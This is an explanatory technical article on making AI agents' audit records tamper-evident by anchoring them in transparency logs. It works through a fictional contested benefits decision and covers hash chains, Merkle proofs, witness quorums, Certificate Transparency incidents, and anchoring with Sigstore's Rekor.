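# Anchoring AI agents' audit records in transparency logs, and what this proves when a decision is contested

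## Agent audit records and the ways they can be falsified

An AI agent's audit record is an entry, kept for later examination, stating what the agent received, decided or did. When someone disputes an agent's decision, these records are often the only trace of how the agent reached it. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, normally holds the records and may also have the most to gain from changing them. To make later changes detectable, the operator can anchor the records by placing a short fingerprint of them in a log or ledger outside its control. One such log is a transparency log, a public list that only grows and provides proof that nobody has altered or removed its earlier entries.

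### What an agent does and what its log holds

An agent is an AI model with access to tools, which are functions that let it search a database, send an email or stop a payment. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness runs the model and carries out its tool calls. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The harness receives a user's message and forwards the conversation to the model. The model answers with a tool call, which names a function and its arguments, and the harness executes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also records what happened during the run, so the same code acts on the model's behalf and reports on the action.

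Logs vary widely in what they record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose eight fields for every action: what the model proposed, which policy checks ran on the proposal, whether a human approved it, what command actually ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had read, which versions of the code were loaded and, if one agent was working for another, who delegated the task. They deliberately omit the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between model versions and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log them. Such a log shows what the agent tried to do and what resulted, but not why it did so. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a broader record that includes approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside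 the technical events, so that an investigator can also find out which version of a system was live on a given day and who had authorised it.

An audit record can be too incomplete for an investigation even if nobody has falsified it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

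Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness writes the audit records in each one. Developers' monitoring dashboards and tracing tools do not change this. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that such tools assume that logs remain editable and that the same party produces and reads them. Those assumptions suit debugging but work much less well in a dispute with the operator.

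### A stopped rent payment

A fictional case will serve throughout. A city benefits office uses an agent to review housing support. On 3 March the agent stops a claimant's rent payment on the ground that the claimant earns 1,900 euros a month, when the limit is 1,600. The claimant, who says the true figure is 1,400, appeals on 20 May. The office produces eight records of the run:

| Record | Content |
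|---|---|
| r0 | The harness opens the case |
| r1 | The agent reads the claimant's application |
| r2 | The agent queries the income register, which another public body runs |
| r3 | The register replies: 1,900 euros a month |
| r4 | The agent applies the income rule and finds the claimant over the limit |
| r5 | The agent drafts the letter |
| r6 | An official approves the decision |
| r7 | The agent stops the payment |

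The harness wrote all eight, and for the eleven weeks between the decision and the appeal they sat in the office's own database.

### Why a sealed log can still be rewritten

A hash is a short fingerprint that a function computes from data of any length. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the function be easy to compute and that finding two different inputs with the same output be infeasible. Changing one digit of r3 changes its hash, and nobody can, in practice, compose a different r3 that keeps the old hash.

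Making a digital signature, unlike computing a hash, requires a secret. The signer uses a private key to compute a tag from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those data.

A hash chain ties records together in order, because each hash covers one record and also the hash before it. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The office's chain is then

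h₀ = H(r₀), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) for i = 1, …, 7.

The last value, h₇, depends on all eight records. Suppose somebody at the office changes the figure in r3 and nothing else. A checker who recomputes the chain gets the stored values for h₀, h₁ and h₂, but a different value for h₃. If the editor has also replaced h₃, the mismatch moves to h₄.

But an editor who can write to the whole chain can also recompute the hashes, because H is public. The editor computes a new h₃ from h₂ and the altered r3, a new h₄ from the new h₃ and the untouched r4, and so on up to h₇, then overwrites the five stored values. Every check now passes, and nothing in the office's chain shows that a different one ever existed. Signatures prevent this only if the editor cannot use the signing key. An operator that signs its own log has the key, so it can re-sign the five entries.

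A copy of the old h₇ held by someone else would reveal the edit. Kodathala, whose own tool keeps a hash-chained log, concedes that a privileged rewrite of the entire audit database can be detected only if someone has anchored the chain's latest hash externally. Zhao (2026) likewise argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that verifying a signed and chained log authenticates the entries the operator supplies, but cannot rule out a rewritten chain unless an independent party holds a checkpoint.

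Some common descriptions of these techniques therefore overstate the protection they provide. Dai and colleagues use the word "seal" for a hash chain or signature that the writer of a record computes over it, and they say a seal shows that the record has not changed since it was written. This is true if the only threat is an intruder who can edit the file but cannot recompute the seal. The writer, however, can change the record and seal it again. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. The scale does not account for who holds the key, so a log could get the top grade even if its operator could rewrite all of it. Most agent systems lack even this limited protection. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records against silent modification at all.

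### From laboratory notebooks to agent logs

The idea of giving outsiders a fingerprint is older than the web. Haber and Stornetta, who worked at the American research company Bellcore, started from the laboratory notebook. An inventor makes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank and has a notary stamp the book from time to time. Tampering leaves marks on the paper, and the notary has seen the book. A digital file lacks both safeguards, because an edit leaves no trace on the disk and a colluding time-stamping service could sign any date.

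Their remedy was to make the service's customers into each other's witnesses. A customer sends the service only the hash of a document, which keeps the document private. The service returns a signed certificate that contains the hash, the time and a link to the certificate before it. For the nth request the link is

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)),

where t is the time, id the customer's number and y the hash of the customer's document. Anyone who doubts certificate n can ask customer n+1 to produce the next one and see whether it contains the right link, then go on to customer n+2, for as long as the doubt lasts. The service cannot slip a document into last month's sequence, because last month's certificates are already in the hands of strangers. Haber and Stornetta found one attack that remained, which was to prepare an entire fake chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.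 In their setting this takes a crowd of accomplices. The benefits office needs none, since it holds every link itself. The mathematics of the two chains is much the same, and the difference in what they prove comes from who has the pieces.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, consider a different attacker, one who captures the machine that keeps the log. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to authenticate each log entry, then hashes that key to get the next one and destroys the old one. Because the hash cannot be reversed, an attacker who captures the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can derive every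 key from the starting key and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no technique can protect entries written after an attacker captures the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They also acknowledged that cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting a log. It can only make the deletion detectable, and only once the machine reports to the trusted computer. The scheme has a further weakness when the operator is the suspect, because it relies on the machine destroying its old keys, and an operator that controlled the machine from the first entry could have kept copies.

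*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the logger, the party that keeps the log, starts out honest. The logger is the log's sole author and signer, which is very nearly the position of an agent's operator. Auditing keeps the logger honest. Each time it adds an event, the logger must publish a signed commitment to the entire log so far. The client that sent the event must pass this commitment to auditors at once, and the auditors can later demand proof that the logger's successive commitments agree about the past. If nobody runs these checks, tampering goes undiscovered. The design also makes proofs much smaller. To prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure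 that Certificate Transparency later used for its public logs of website certificates.

The agent audit tools of 2026 reuse these parts. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026, revised in August) proposes a common format that chains records with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and makes signatures optional. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole agent sessions. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents with no standing as standards. According to another draft at the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events but not how a user's intent led, through delegation and authorisation, to the action.

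Asqav, an open-source library, signs each agent action and chains it to the previous one. Its author told Help Net Security (*Asqav*, April 2026) that if someone tampers with an entry "the chain breaks and verification fails". A chain alone gives that protection only if the person who alters an entry cannot recompute the ones after it. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built PunkGo, which records agents' actions on a person's own computer in a Merkle tree. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrative access to the machine can stop the software, alter the stored data and rebuild the tree, and that PunkGo does not yet defend against this. Bindschaedler and colleagues send fingerprints of their records to a public blockchain. They measured a median delay of about 48 microseconds per recorded event, so processing time is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

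### Five histories behind one file

Dai and colleagues name three ways a record can go wrong: an omission removes something that happened, a rewrite changes it, and a fabrication adds something that never happened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives a longer list for agents in organisations, including manipulated tool-call records, unclear human approvals and incomplete capture of what agents send one another. In the benefits case, the eight records that the claimant receives are consistent with at least five different histories.

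Somebody may have edited r3 after the appeal. In this scenario, the register returned earnings of 1,400 euros for the claimant on 3 March, the harness recorded 1,400, and the agent misapplied the rule. When the appeal arrived, a member of staff saw the mistake, changed the figure to 1,900 and recomputed the chain.

Another possibility is that r3 was wrong from the start. The register sent 1,400, but because of a fault, the harness added a back payment to the monthly figure and recorded 1,900. Nobody has changed the record since.

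The approval in r6 may never have happened. Perhaps the harness marks a case as approved when no official has opened it within a day. Zhao says that agents often record their own approvals, and invents a similar case for teaching. An agent emails a document to an outside address, and its log holds a confirmation under a user's name. The agent's own chat interface wrote that confirmation, and the separate server that issues permissions has no permission on file for the email. The confirmation shows little more than that the interface logged an event under somebody's account. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature or token that binds the approver to the specific action.

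The records may also omit a second query. Suppose the agent queried the register again a minute later, after the entry had been corrected, and the register returned 1,400, but the harness recorded neither the query nor the result. The records would still run from r0 to r7 without a gap. Real harnesses lose material this way without anyone being dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies for this reason or one other. Each of those records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record outside the harness.

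Finally, the register itself may have been wrong. It may have filed another person's earnings under the claimant's number and sent 1,900, which the harness copied accurately. The claimant still lost the rent payment, but this error fits none of the three faults that Dai and colleagues name, since every record is a true account of what the agent saw and did.

All five histories end in the same eight records, word for word, with a hash chain that verifies, even though they call for very different remedies and in one of them somebody has forged evidence. Which of the five anchoring would expose depends first on whether past entries in the outside log could be changed.

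## How a log proves that its history has not been rewritten

The operator of an outside log holds every entry and hash in it and could try to rewrite them, just as the benefits office could with its own chain. A transparency log differs in that its operator regularly signs and distributes a checkpoint, a short statement that gives the number of entries and a single root hash that depends on all of them. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) adds the time, which brings a checkpoint to 112 bytes: 32 for the root hash, 8 for the size, 8 for the time and 64 for the signature.

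Anyone who has kept an old checkpoint can test the log against it without downloading the whole log. One proof shows that a particular entry is among those the checkpoint covers, and another shows that a newer checkpoint covers all the older entries unchanged. Both proofs depend on how the log computes its root hash.

### The tree over the eight records

Transparency logs usually compute the root with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, set out the exact rules for version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. With SHA-256 as the hash function, each record becomes a leaf,

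leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ record),

and each pair of hashes becomes a node above them,

node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right),

where 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes in front of the data.

Suppose that on 3 March the office's harness sent each of its records to such a log as soon as it wrote them, and that the log holds nothing else. (A real log would hold many other people's entries too, and the office would send it hashes, since r3 contains somebody's earnings.) Write a3 for the leaf of r3, N03 for the node that covers r0 to r3, and R8 for the root of all eight:

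```
                  R8
           /              \
        N03                N47
       /    \             /    \
    N01     N23        N45     N67
    / \     / \        / \     / \
   a0 a1   a2 a3      a4 a5   a6 a7
```

The two prefixes differ so that a node cannot pass for a record. Without them, N23 would be the hash of the 64 bytes a2 ‖ a3. A forger could present those same 64 bytes as a record, whose leaf hash would also be N23, and so "prove" that the log contained an entry that nobody had submitted. With the prefixes, the input to a leaf hash never equals the input to a node hash. This protects what Laurie and colleagues call second-preimage resistance, which means that, given one input, nobody can find another with the same hash.

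### Proving that r3 is in the log

The claimant's lawyer has r3 as the office disclosed it and a checkpoint that gives the size as 8 and the root as R8. To show that r3 is among the eight, the log sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes the lawyer lacks on the way from r3 up to the root. There are three of them: a2, N01 and N47. Writing H for SHA-256, the lawyer computes

a3 = H(0x00 ‖ r3)
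N23 = H(0x01 ‖ a2 ‖ a3)
N03 = H(0x01 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)
R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

and compares the last value with the root in the checkpoint. The record's position determines which hash goes on which side. In binary, 3 is 011. Reading from the right, each 1 tells the lawyer to put the supplied hash on the left and each 0 to put it on the right, so the proof also fixes where in the sequence r3 stands.

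In the first of the five histories, a member of staff changed 1,400 to 1,900 after the appeal. The lawyer hashes the altered r3 and gets a different a3, so the values at every level above differ too. The office could repair its own chain by overwriting five hashes, but to pass the lawyer's check it would have to break SHA-256 to find three hashes that lead from the altered record to the old root. The lawyer therefore detects the edit, provided that the lawyer's R8 is the root the log signed in March.

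Proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. A proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and a proof for a log of a billion needs at most 30, or 960 bytes. Zhang measured PunkGo's proofs at 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes, the expected number for a log of that size.

### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

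An inclusion proof concerns a single checkpoint. Suppose an auditor took a checkpoint on 3 March when the log held only r0 to r5, before the approval and the stopped payment. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the rules split the list at the largest power of two below it, here 4, so the root of the six was

R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45).

The auditor comes back later and receives a checkpoint of size 8. A consistency proof between the two consists of N45, N67 and N03. The auditor first recomputes the old root from N03 and N45, as above, and checks it against the checkpoint from the first visit. Then the auditor computes the new one:

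N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

The proof works because both calculations use N03 and N45. If the log's keeper had altered r3 between the two visits, the new tree would contain a different node in place of N03. The first calculation would fail if the keeper sent the new node, and the second would fail if the keeper sent the old one. The auditor can check this without reading any entries. The proof can be shorter when the old size is a power of two, because the old root is then a node of the new tree. From size 4 to size 8, for example, N47 alone is enough. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit at one hash more than the height of the tree, so a consistency proof for a log of a billion entries takes less than a kilobyte.

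An honest log keeper cannot repair its own mistakes either. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a failure in a certificate log called Yeti 2022. Ayer runs a monitor, which reads a log's entries to find ones that should not be there. It also recomputes the log's roots from those entries. On 30 June 2021, the root it computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one Yeti had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066 and flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until one result fitted the tree. A single bit had changed before the log signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The keeper could not alter the entry to fit the wrong hash, because that would mean reversing SHA-256, and could not sign a corrected root for the same size, because that would contradict the checkpoint already in circulation.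 The log therefore had to stop accepting new entries. In September 2025, a software bug put incorrect data into the tree at two places in a log run by the network operator IPng Networks, and the operator retired that log too (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

### Two histories under one signature

The lawyer and the auditor may still be looking at different logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the log's keeper is willing to help the office. In March the log registered the genuine r3, with earnings of 1,400 euros, and in April the auditor took a checkpoint of all eight records. After the appeal, the keeper builds a second tree, identical except that r3 gives 1,900, signs its root and shows only this tree to the lawyer. The lawyer's inclusion proof passes, and the lawyer has no older checkpoint to compare. The keeper goes on extending both trees, so the auditor's proofs pass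 too, as will the lawyer's consistency proof if the lawyer returns a month later.

Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a dishonest keeper can maintain a separate version of the log for every client and carry out each operation correctly on each version, so no further proof from the same log would expose the deception. Laurie and colleagues concede that a Certificate Transparency log can evade the auditing in their specification by showing inconsistent views to different clients. The specification leaves the remedy to other mechanisms, and they say that until those exist, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

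The fraud leaves evidence, but it is split between two people. The auditor has a signed checkpoint with size 8 and root R8, and the lawyer has one with size 8 and a different root. Anyone who compares them can tell that the keeper has signed incompatible histories. If the sizes differed, the keeper could not produce a consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

Something close to this happened in 2016, apparently through carelessness. Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, ran a public certificate log and a test log with the same signing key. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, described submitting a certificate to the test log. The log returned a signed promise that browsers could not distinguish from one issued by the public log, yet several days later the certificate was still missing from the public log. Ayer confirmed the shared key and argued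 that two validly signed checkpoints with no consistency proof between them must count as incontrovertible proof of misbehaviour. If a keeper could answer that one came from another log, the checkpoints would be worthless as evidence. Chrome stopped treating the log as qualified from 30 May, even though Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, acknowledged that the cause was innocent. The problem was found because an outsider noticed the shared key and tested it, and no automatic comparison of checkpoints had detected it.

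### Gossip

Arrangements for a log's users to compare checkpoints are called gossip. Designers have proposed them since the early years of Certificate Transparency, but in 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues reported almost no deployment. The existing proposals needed changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers and similar equipment collect checkpoints from passing unencrypted traffic, to spare users the effort. A dishonest keeper who could not tell which connections were being observed would then have trouble maintaining a split view. The paper acknowledges that gossip after the event cannot help a client if an attacker controls the client's path to the collecting equipment.

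If users rely on the server they distrust to compare what it has shown them, its keeper can alter their messages. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) addresses this problem for messaging services, where the server that publishes people's encryption keys also carries their messages. Signing the messages does not solve it, because users lose their phones and need new keys, and the server distributes those keys. According to the paper, every earlier system depends on an external bulletin board that everybody can read, a blockchain, or gossip over another channel. The paper's own protocol relies on users' contacts. A person who resets a key meets one contact outside the system, for instance to scan a code on a phone, and the others accept the new key once a majority of the person's contacts and contacts' contacts have confirmed it. Either everyone then sees the same data or somebody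 obtains proof that the server cheated. But the protocol assumes that all users are online in every round, and Kucherenko and colleagues do not consider it ready for deployment.

A lawyer with one client and one appeal has no such circle of contacts. They look at the log once, months after the event, and have no particular reason to know that an auditor has looked at it too.

### Witnesses and the quorum rule

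A witness is an independent party that checks a new checkpoint before anyone relies on it, and countersigns it if it extends the last checkpoint the witness saw. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed having a large group of witnesses jointly sign an authority's statement before clients receive it. The authority then has to communicate with the group each time it signs something. Membership also has to be restricted, because an attacker who can enrol at will can fill the group with fake witnesses. The paper recommends using gossip alongside witnessing because gossip is open to anyone.

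Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified the design so that witnesses don't have to communicate with each other. The log sends each witness its new checkpoint. The witness checks the log's signature and sends back the newest checkpoint it has stored, and the log must return a consistency proof between the two. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint and will sign it for clients that request it. If the proof fails, the witness has two conflicting signed checkpoints to pass on for investigation. A client accepts a checkpoint only when enough witnesses have signed it.

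One witness can confirm only that the history it has seen has not been rewritten. The log's keeper could show one history to some witnesses and a different one to the others, so the lawyer has to decide how many witnesses' signatures to require.

Let there be n witnesses, of whom f are dishonest and will sign anything, and let k be the number of signatures a client requires. Suppose that two conflicting checkpoints both reach k. Together they carry 2k signatures, and only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them signed both. If that number is greater than f, at least one witness who signed both is honest. But an honest witness signs a second checkpoint only after checking that it extends the first, and a conflicting one does not. So two conflicting checkpoints cannot both pass if

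2k > n + f.

With ten witnesses, two of them dishonest, 2k must exceed 12, so k must be at least 7. At 7, the two checkpoints would carry 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have signed both, and at least two of those four would be honest. At 6, the attack works because the two dishonest witnesses can sign both checkpoints while four honest witnesses sign the version they were shown and the other four sign the other version, so each checkpoint gets six signatures.

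Meiklejohn and colleagues prove an equivalent rule. Under the formula, a client who demands every witness's signature is safe as long as at least one witness is honest. But any one witness can then block the log by refusing to sign or going offline. If the threshold is 7 of 10 and the two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, seven of the eight honest ones must be available.

A bare majority of witnesses, such as three of five or two of three, satisfies the inequality only if f is zero, because two majorities that sign conflicting histories may share only one witness, and that witness may be dishonest. Such thresholds are in use. Sigsum, a free-software project for transparency logs, lets each verifier choose a policy that lists the logs and witnesses it accepts and the number of signatures it requires. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) shows a test policy that requires two of three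 witnesses, a threshold chosen for reliability. This policy protects against a dishonest log operator only if no witness colludes with the operator.

The proof also assumes that the lawyer and the auditor use the same set of witnesses. If the office supplies the lawyer's list, it can choose witnesses run by its friends. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changes in the set to future research and suggest that existing certificate logs could act as witnesses for one another, since the list of those logs is public and fairly stable.

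### How far witnessing had got by late 2026

The number f depends on who controls the witnesses, which a count of machines can hide. Sigsum's first policy for production use accepts two logs and three witnesses. Different companies run the witnesses, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. If the parent cheated, f would be 3 out of 3 and no threshold would help. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes fifteen ArmoredWitness devices, purpose-built machines with open hardware and software, held by trusted custodians around the world. TrustFabric, a team at Google, develops all fifteen, and the article counts them as a single "reputational unit". Spreading the devices among custodians makes it harder to coerce them all, but together the devices still give a client only one independent judgement.

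Most of the other witnesses were still being tested. As of April 2026, Google offered one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another, which has uptime monitoring but does not page anybody when it fails. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the company's testing and staging witnesses were running in late November, and its production witness was under construction with no launch date. Capacity does not seem to be the obstacle, as IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. Sigstore, whose log Rekor is a likely place to store agent records, is building witnessing into Rekor's second version, according to its *Rekor v2 GA*. The cryptography is ready, but an operator in 2026 would have struggled to find ten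 independent organisations that had promised to keep a witness online.

### Recording an entry and noticing it

Witnesses do not look at what a log contains. As transparency.dev explains, a witness for a log of device software could not tell whether the entries were legitimate software, and because witnesses don't check this, one witness can serve almost any log. A false r3 would therefore get its countersignatures as readily as a true one, provided it was in the log from the start. Monitors are responsible for finding bad entries, and how well that works has been tested by far the longest in Certificate Transparency.

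When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates for sites they did not own. One of these, for Google's domains, was used to intercept internet users' connections in Iran. Browsers trusted the certificates because DigiNotar's signature was genuine, and Google had no list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

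Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to include it. Many browsers now reject a certificate without such promises from at least two logs. The logs also accept wrongly issued certificates. Laurie and colleagues state that logging does not prevent misissuance and only lets interested parties detect it. The owner of a domain, or somebody acting for the owner, must therefore read the logs and object to any certificate wrongly issued for it.

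The internet company Cloudflare failed to do so for about eighteen months. Its public service at the address 1.1.1.1 translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also submitted the certificates to public logs. Cloudflare doesn't give the dates of logging, but authorities normally log a certificate at about the time they issue it, so the first had probably been on view since early 2024. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before anyone complained, five of them within about half an hour of issue.

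The first public objection was posted on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received reports through its bug-reporting programme on 2 and 3 September but misjudged both. Only a message to a public mailing list on 3 September got its attention. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) listed the certificates that day and noted that three were still valid.

Cloudflare was better placed to notice than most organisations, because it runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers when somebody issues a certificate for their domains. By its own account, it "failed three times". The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters could not cope with the number of certificates issued in Cloudflare's name, and the alerts were so noisy that the company had not turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare had made a similar mistake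 as a log operator in July 2025, when its monitor detected and recorded a fault in one of the company's own logs but did not issue an alert (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina was not trying to hide them, so the case is better evidence about detection than about deterrence. But someone who had deliberately obtained a certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have had the same eighteen months before it was detected. A log can deter only people who expect someone to check it. Cloudflare had the most reason to check, but its monitor raised no alert, and it calls the detection lucky. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 also does not require proof that a certificate was logged, so a less open authority could have kept the certificates out of the logs.

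The logs were very useful once people looked at them. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates fifteen minutes after declaring an incident. It could also search all the certificates issued in its name and report that it had found no other unauthorised ones. In disputes over an agent's decision, too, often nobody will open the log until an appeal arrives. An anchored record can still help the claimant, but it will not have discouraged the office from making the same error with claimants who never appealed.

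*SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, finds the same gap between publication and accountability outside computing. It reviews a study of English local authorities, which had to publish datasets after the government abolished their formal audits. Accountability weakened because the data came with little context and citizens had neither the time nor the means to do the auditors' work.

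The benefits office's entries would be harder to monitor than certificates. Cloudflare knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can recognize a certificate for 1.1.1.1 that it didn't order. A claimant who reads the log in March sees hashes, does not know which of them concern the rent payment, and may not yet know that an agent has reviewed the case. Sigstore provides a program for monitoring Rekor, called rekor-monitor, and the office could use a similar program to detect someone else using its signing key. The program could not detect that r6 records an approval no official gave. The official could recognize the false approval, but only if someone showed them the record that matches the hash.

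## Anchoring an agent's records with Sigstore or a SCITT service

An operator can anchor its records without building its own transparency log. Sigstore, a free public service that software developers use to sign their releases, runs a log called Rekor that accepts a signed hash of any file. A newer standard, SCITT, describes logs that check each statement against published rules before registering it. The benefits office could have used Rekor or a SCITT log on 3 March.

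### From a login to a log entry

Suppose the office's harness anchors each run as soon as it ends. It arranges the eight records in its own Merkle tree, computes the root R8, and signs R8 with Cosign, Sigstore's signing program. Cosign creates a new key pair in memory, then ties the public key to an identity through a login, so nobody has to guard a signing key for years.

The login yields an identity token, a short statement signed by an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. A person's token contains an email address, and a program's token contains a workload identity, the name of the running program. As Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes, Cosign signs the name in the token with the new private key, then sends the signature, the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio downloads the identity provider's public keys to check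 the token, then checks the signature to confirm that the sender holds the private key. If both checks pass, Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the identity to the public key. It enters the certificate in its own public log, which is separate from Rekor. The office can search this log for certificates that somebody else has obtained in its name.

Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the lifetime of these certificates as ten minutes. Within that time Cosign signs R8, discards the private key, and sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. Cosign saves everything a later verifier will need in one file, called a bundle: the signature, the certificate, the log entry with its proof, and any timestamps.

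When the claimant appeals on 20 May, the certificate has been out of date for eleven weeks. This does no harm, because a verifier only has to establish that the signature dates from those ten minutes. The claimant's lawyer receives the eight records and the bundle, and a program on the lawyer's computer should do the following:

1. Recompute R8 from the eight records.
2. Check the signature on R8 with the public key in the certificate.
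3. Check that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the identity in it is the one the office uses for this agent.
4. Check that a trustworthy timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
5. Check that the inclusion proof leads to the root of a checkpoint that the log has signed.
6. Check that the log entry contains this hash, this signature and this public key.

If somebody edited r3 after the appeal, the recomputed root no longer matches and the second check fails. The office could sign the altered records again, but the new certificate and timestamp would date from May. In the other four histories, the eight records pass every check because they were already wrong, incomplete or misleading when the harness signed them.

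### What the log holds and what the office keeps

The public can see the hash, the signature and the identity in the certificate. The claimant's name, the 1,900 euros and the rest of the eight records stay in the office's database, and if the office deletes them, nobody can recover them from the log. The office should sign under a workload identity, because an official who signs with a personal login permanently puts an email address in a public log.

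The office also keeps the bundle, and the lawyer relies on it more than one might expect with a public log. How much more depends on the version of Rekor.

### Rekor v1 and v2

Sigstore released Rekor v2 in October 2025 and planned to make it the default. But by mid-2026 it had decided to keep v1 as the public service's default for the foreseeable future, according to its *rekor evolution*, because v2 requires changes in the programs that use it. The coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will require further changes, and Sigstore hopes to limit the disruption. Version 2 already runs in production, and an operator can choose it through a configuration file. Sigstore has promised a year's notice before it closes v1 to new entries.

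Version 1 accepts eleven types of entry, most of them for particular software formats. Version 2 accepts only two: "hashedrekord", which consists of a hash, a signature and a key or certificate, and "dsse", for signed envelopes with a statement inside. Newer clients register envelopes as hashedrekord entries too, so they no longer send the whole envelope to the log. This is better for agent records, because the envelope might contain a claimant's file. However, some software has not caught up with the change. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which explains how the company signs its AICR software, warns that versions of Cosign before 3.1.0 still write dsse entries to v2, and that no released version of sigstore-go, a common verification library, can verify them. An office with an outdated signing program could therefore anchor records for months and end up with bundles that the other side's software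 rejects.

Version 1 of Sigstore's log lets users look up entries by public key or by the hash of a file, although Sigstore only ever offered the index on a best-effort basis. Version 2 has no search index and no way to request an entry by its hash. When the office uploads a hash, the log returns an inclusion proof, which Sigstore tells users to keep. A lawyer who has the eight records but no bundle would have to read through the log for a matching entry.

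However, reading the whole log is easier in v2. NVIDIA wanted to watch for any entry under its release identity that it had not made. It could not search v1 for a workload identity in a certificate, and when it read entries one by one, the log grew about 50 times faster than NVIDIA could scan it. In v2, entries come in files of 256, which made scanning about a hundred times faster, so one machine can keep up. For v1, Sigstore has offered a searchable copy of the log as a public dataset since August 2025.

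Rekor version 1 attaches a time from its own clock. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, this time is not part of the Merkle tree, so Rekor could change it without detection. Version 2 provides no time, so the client gets a signed timestamp from a separate timestamp authority.

An appeal may also continue after the log that holds the anchor has been frozen. Sigstore periodically replaces the v2 log with a new one at a new address and freezes the old one. NVIDIA describes yearly replacements, while Oversight, a small project that moved its evidence records to Rekor, expects them about every six months in *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2*. A frozen log can still be read for verification, but the office has to record which log it used.

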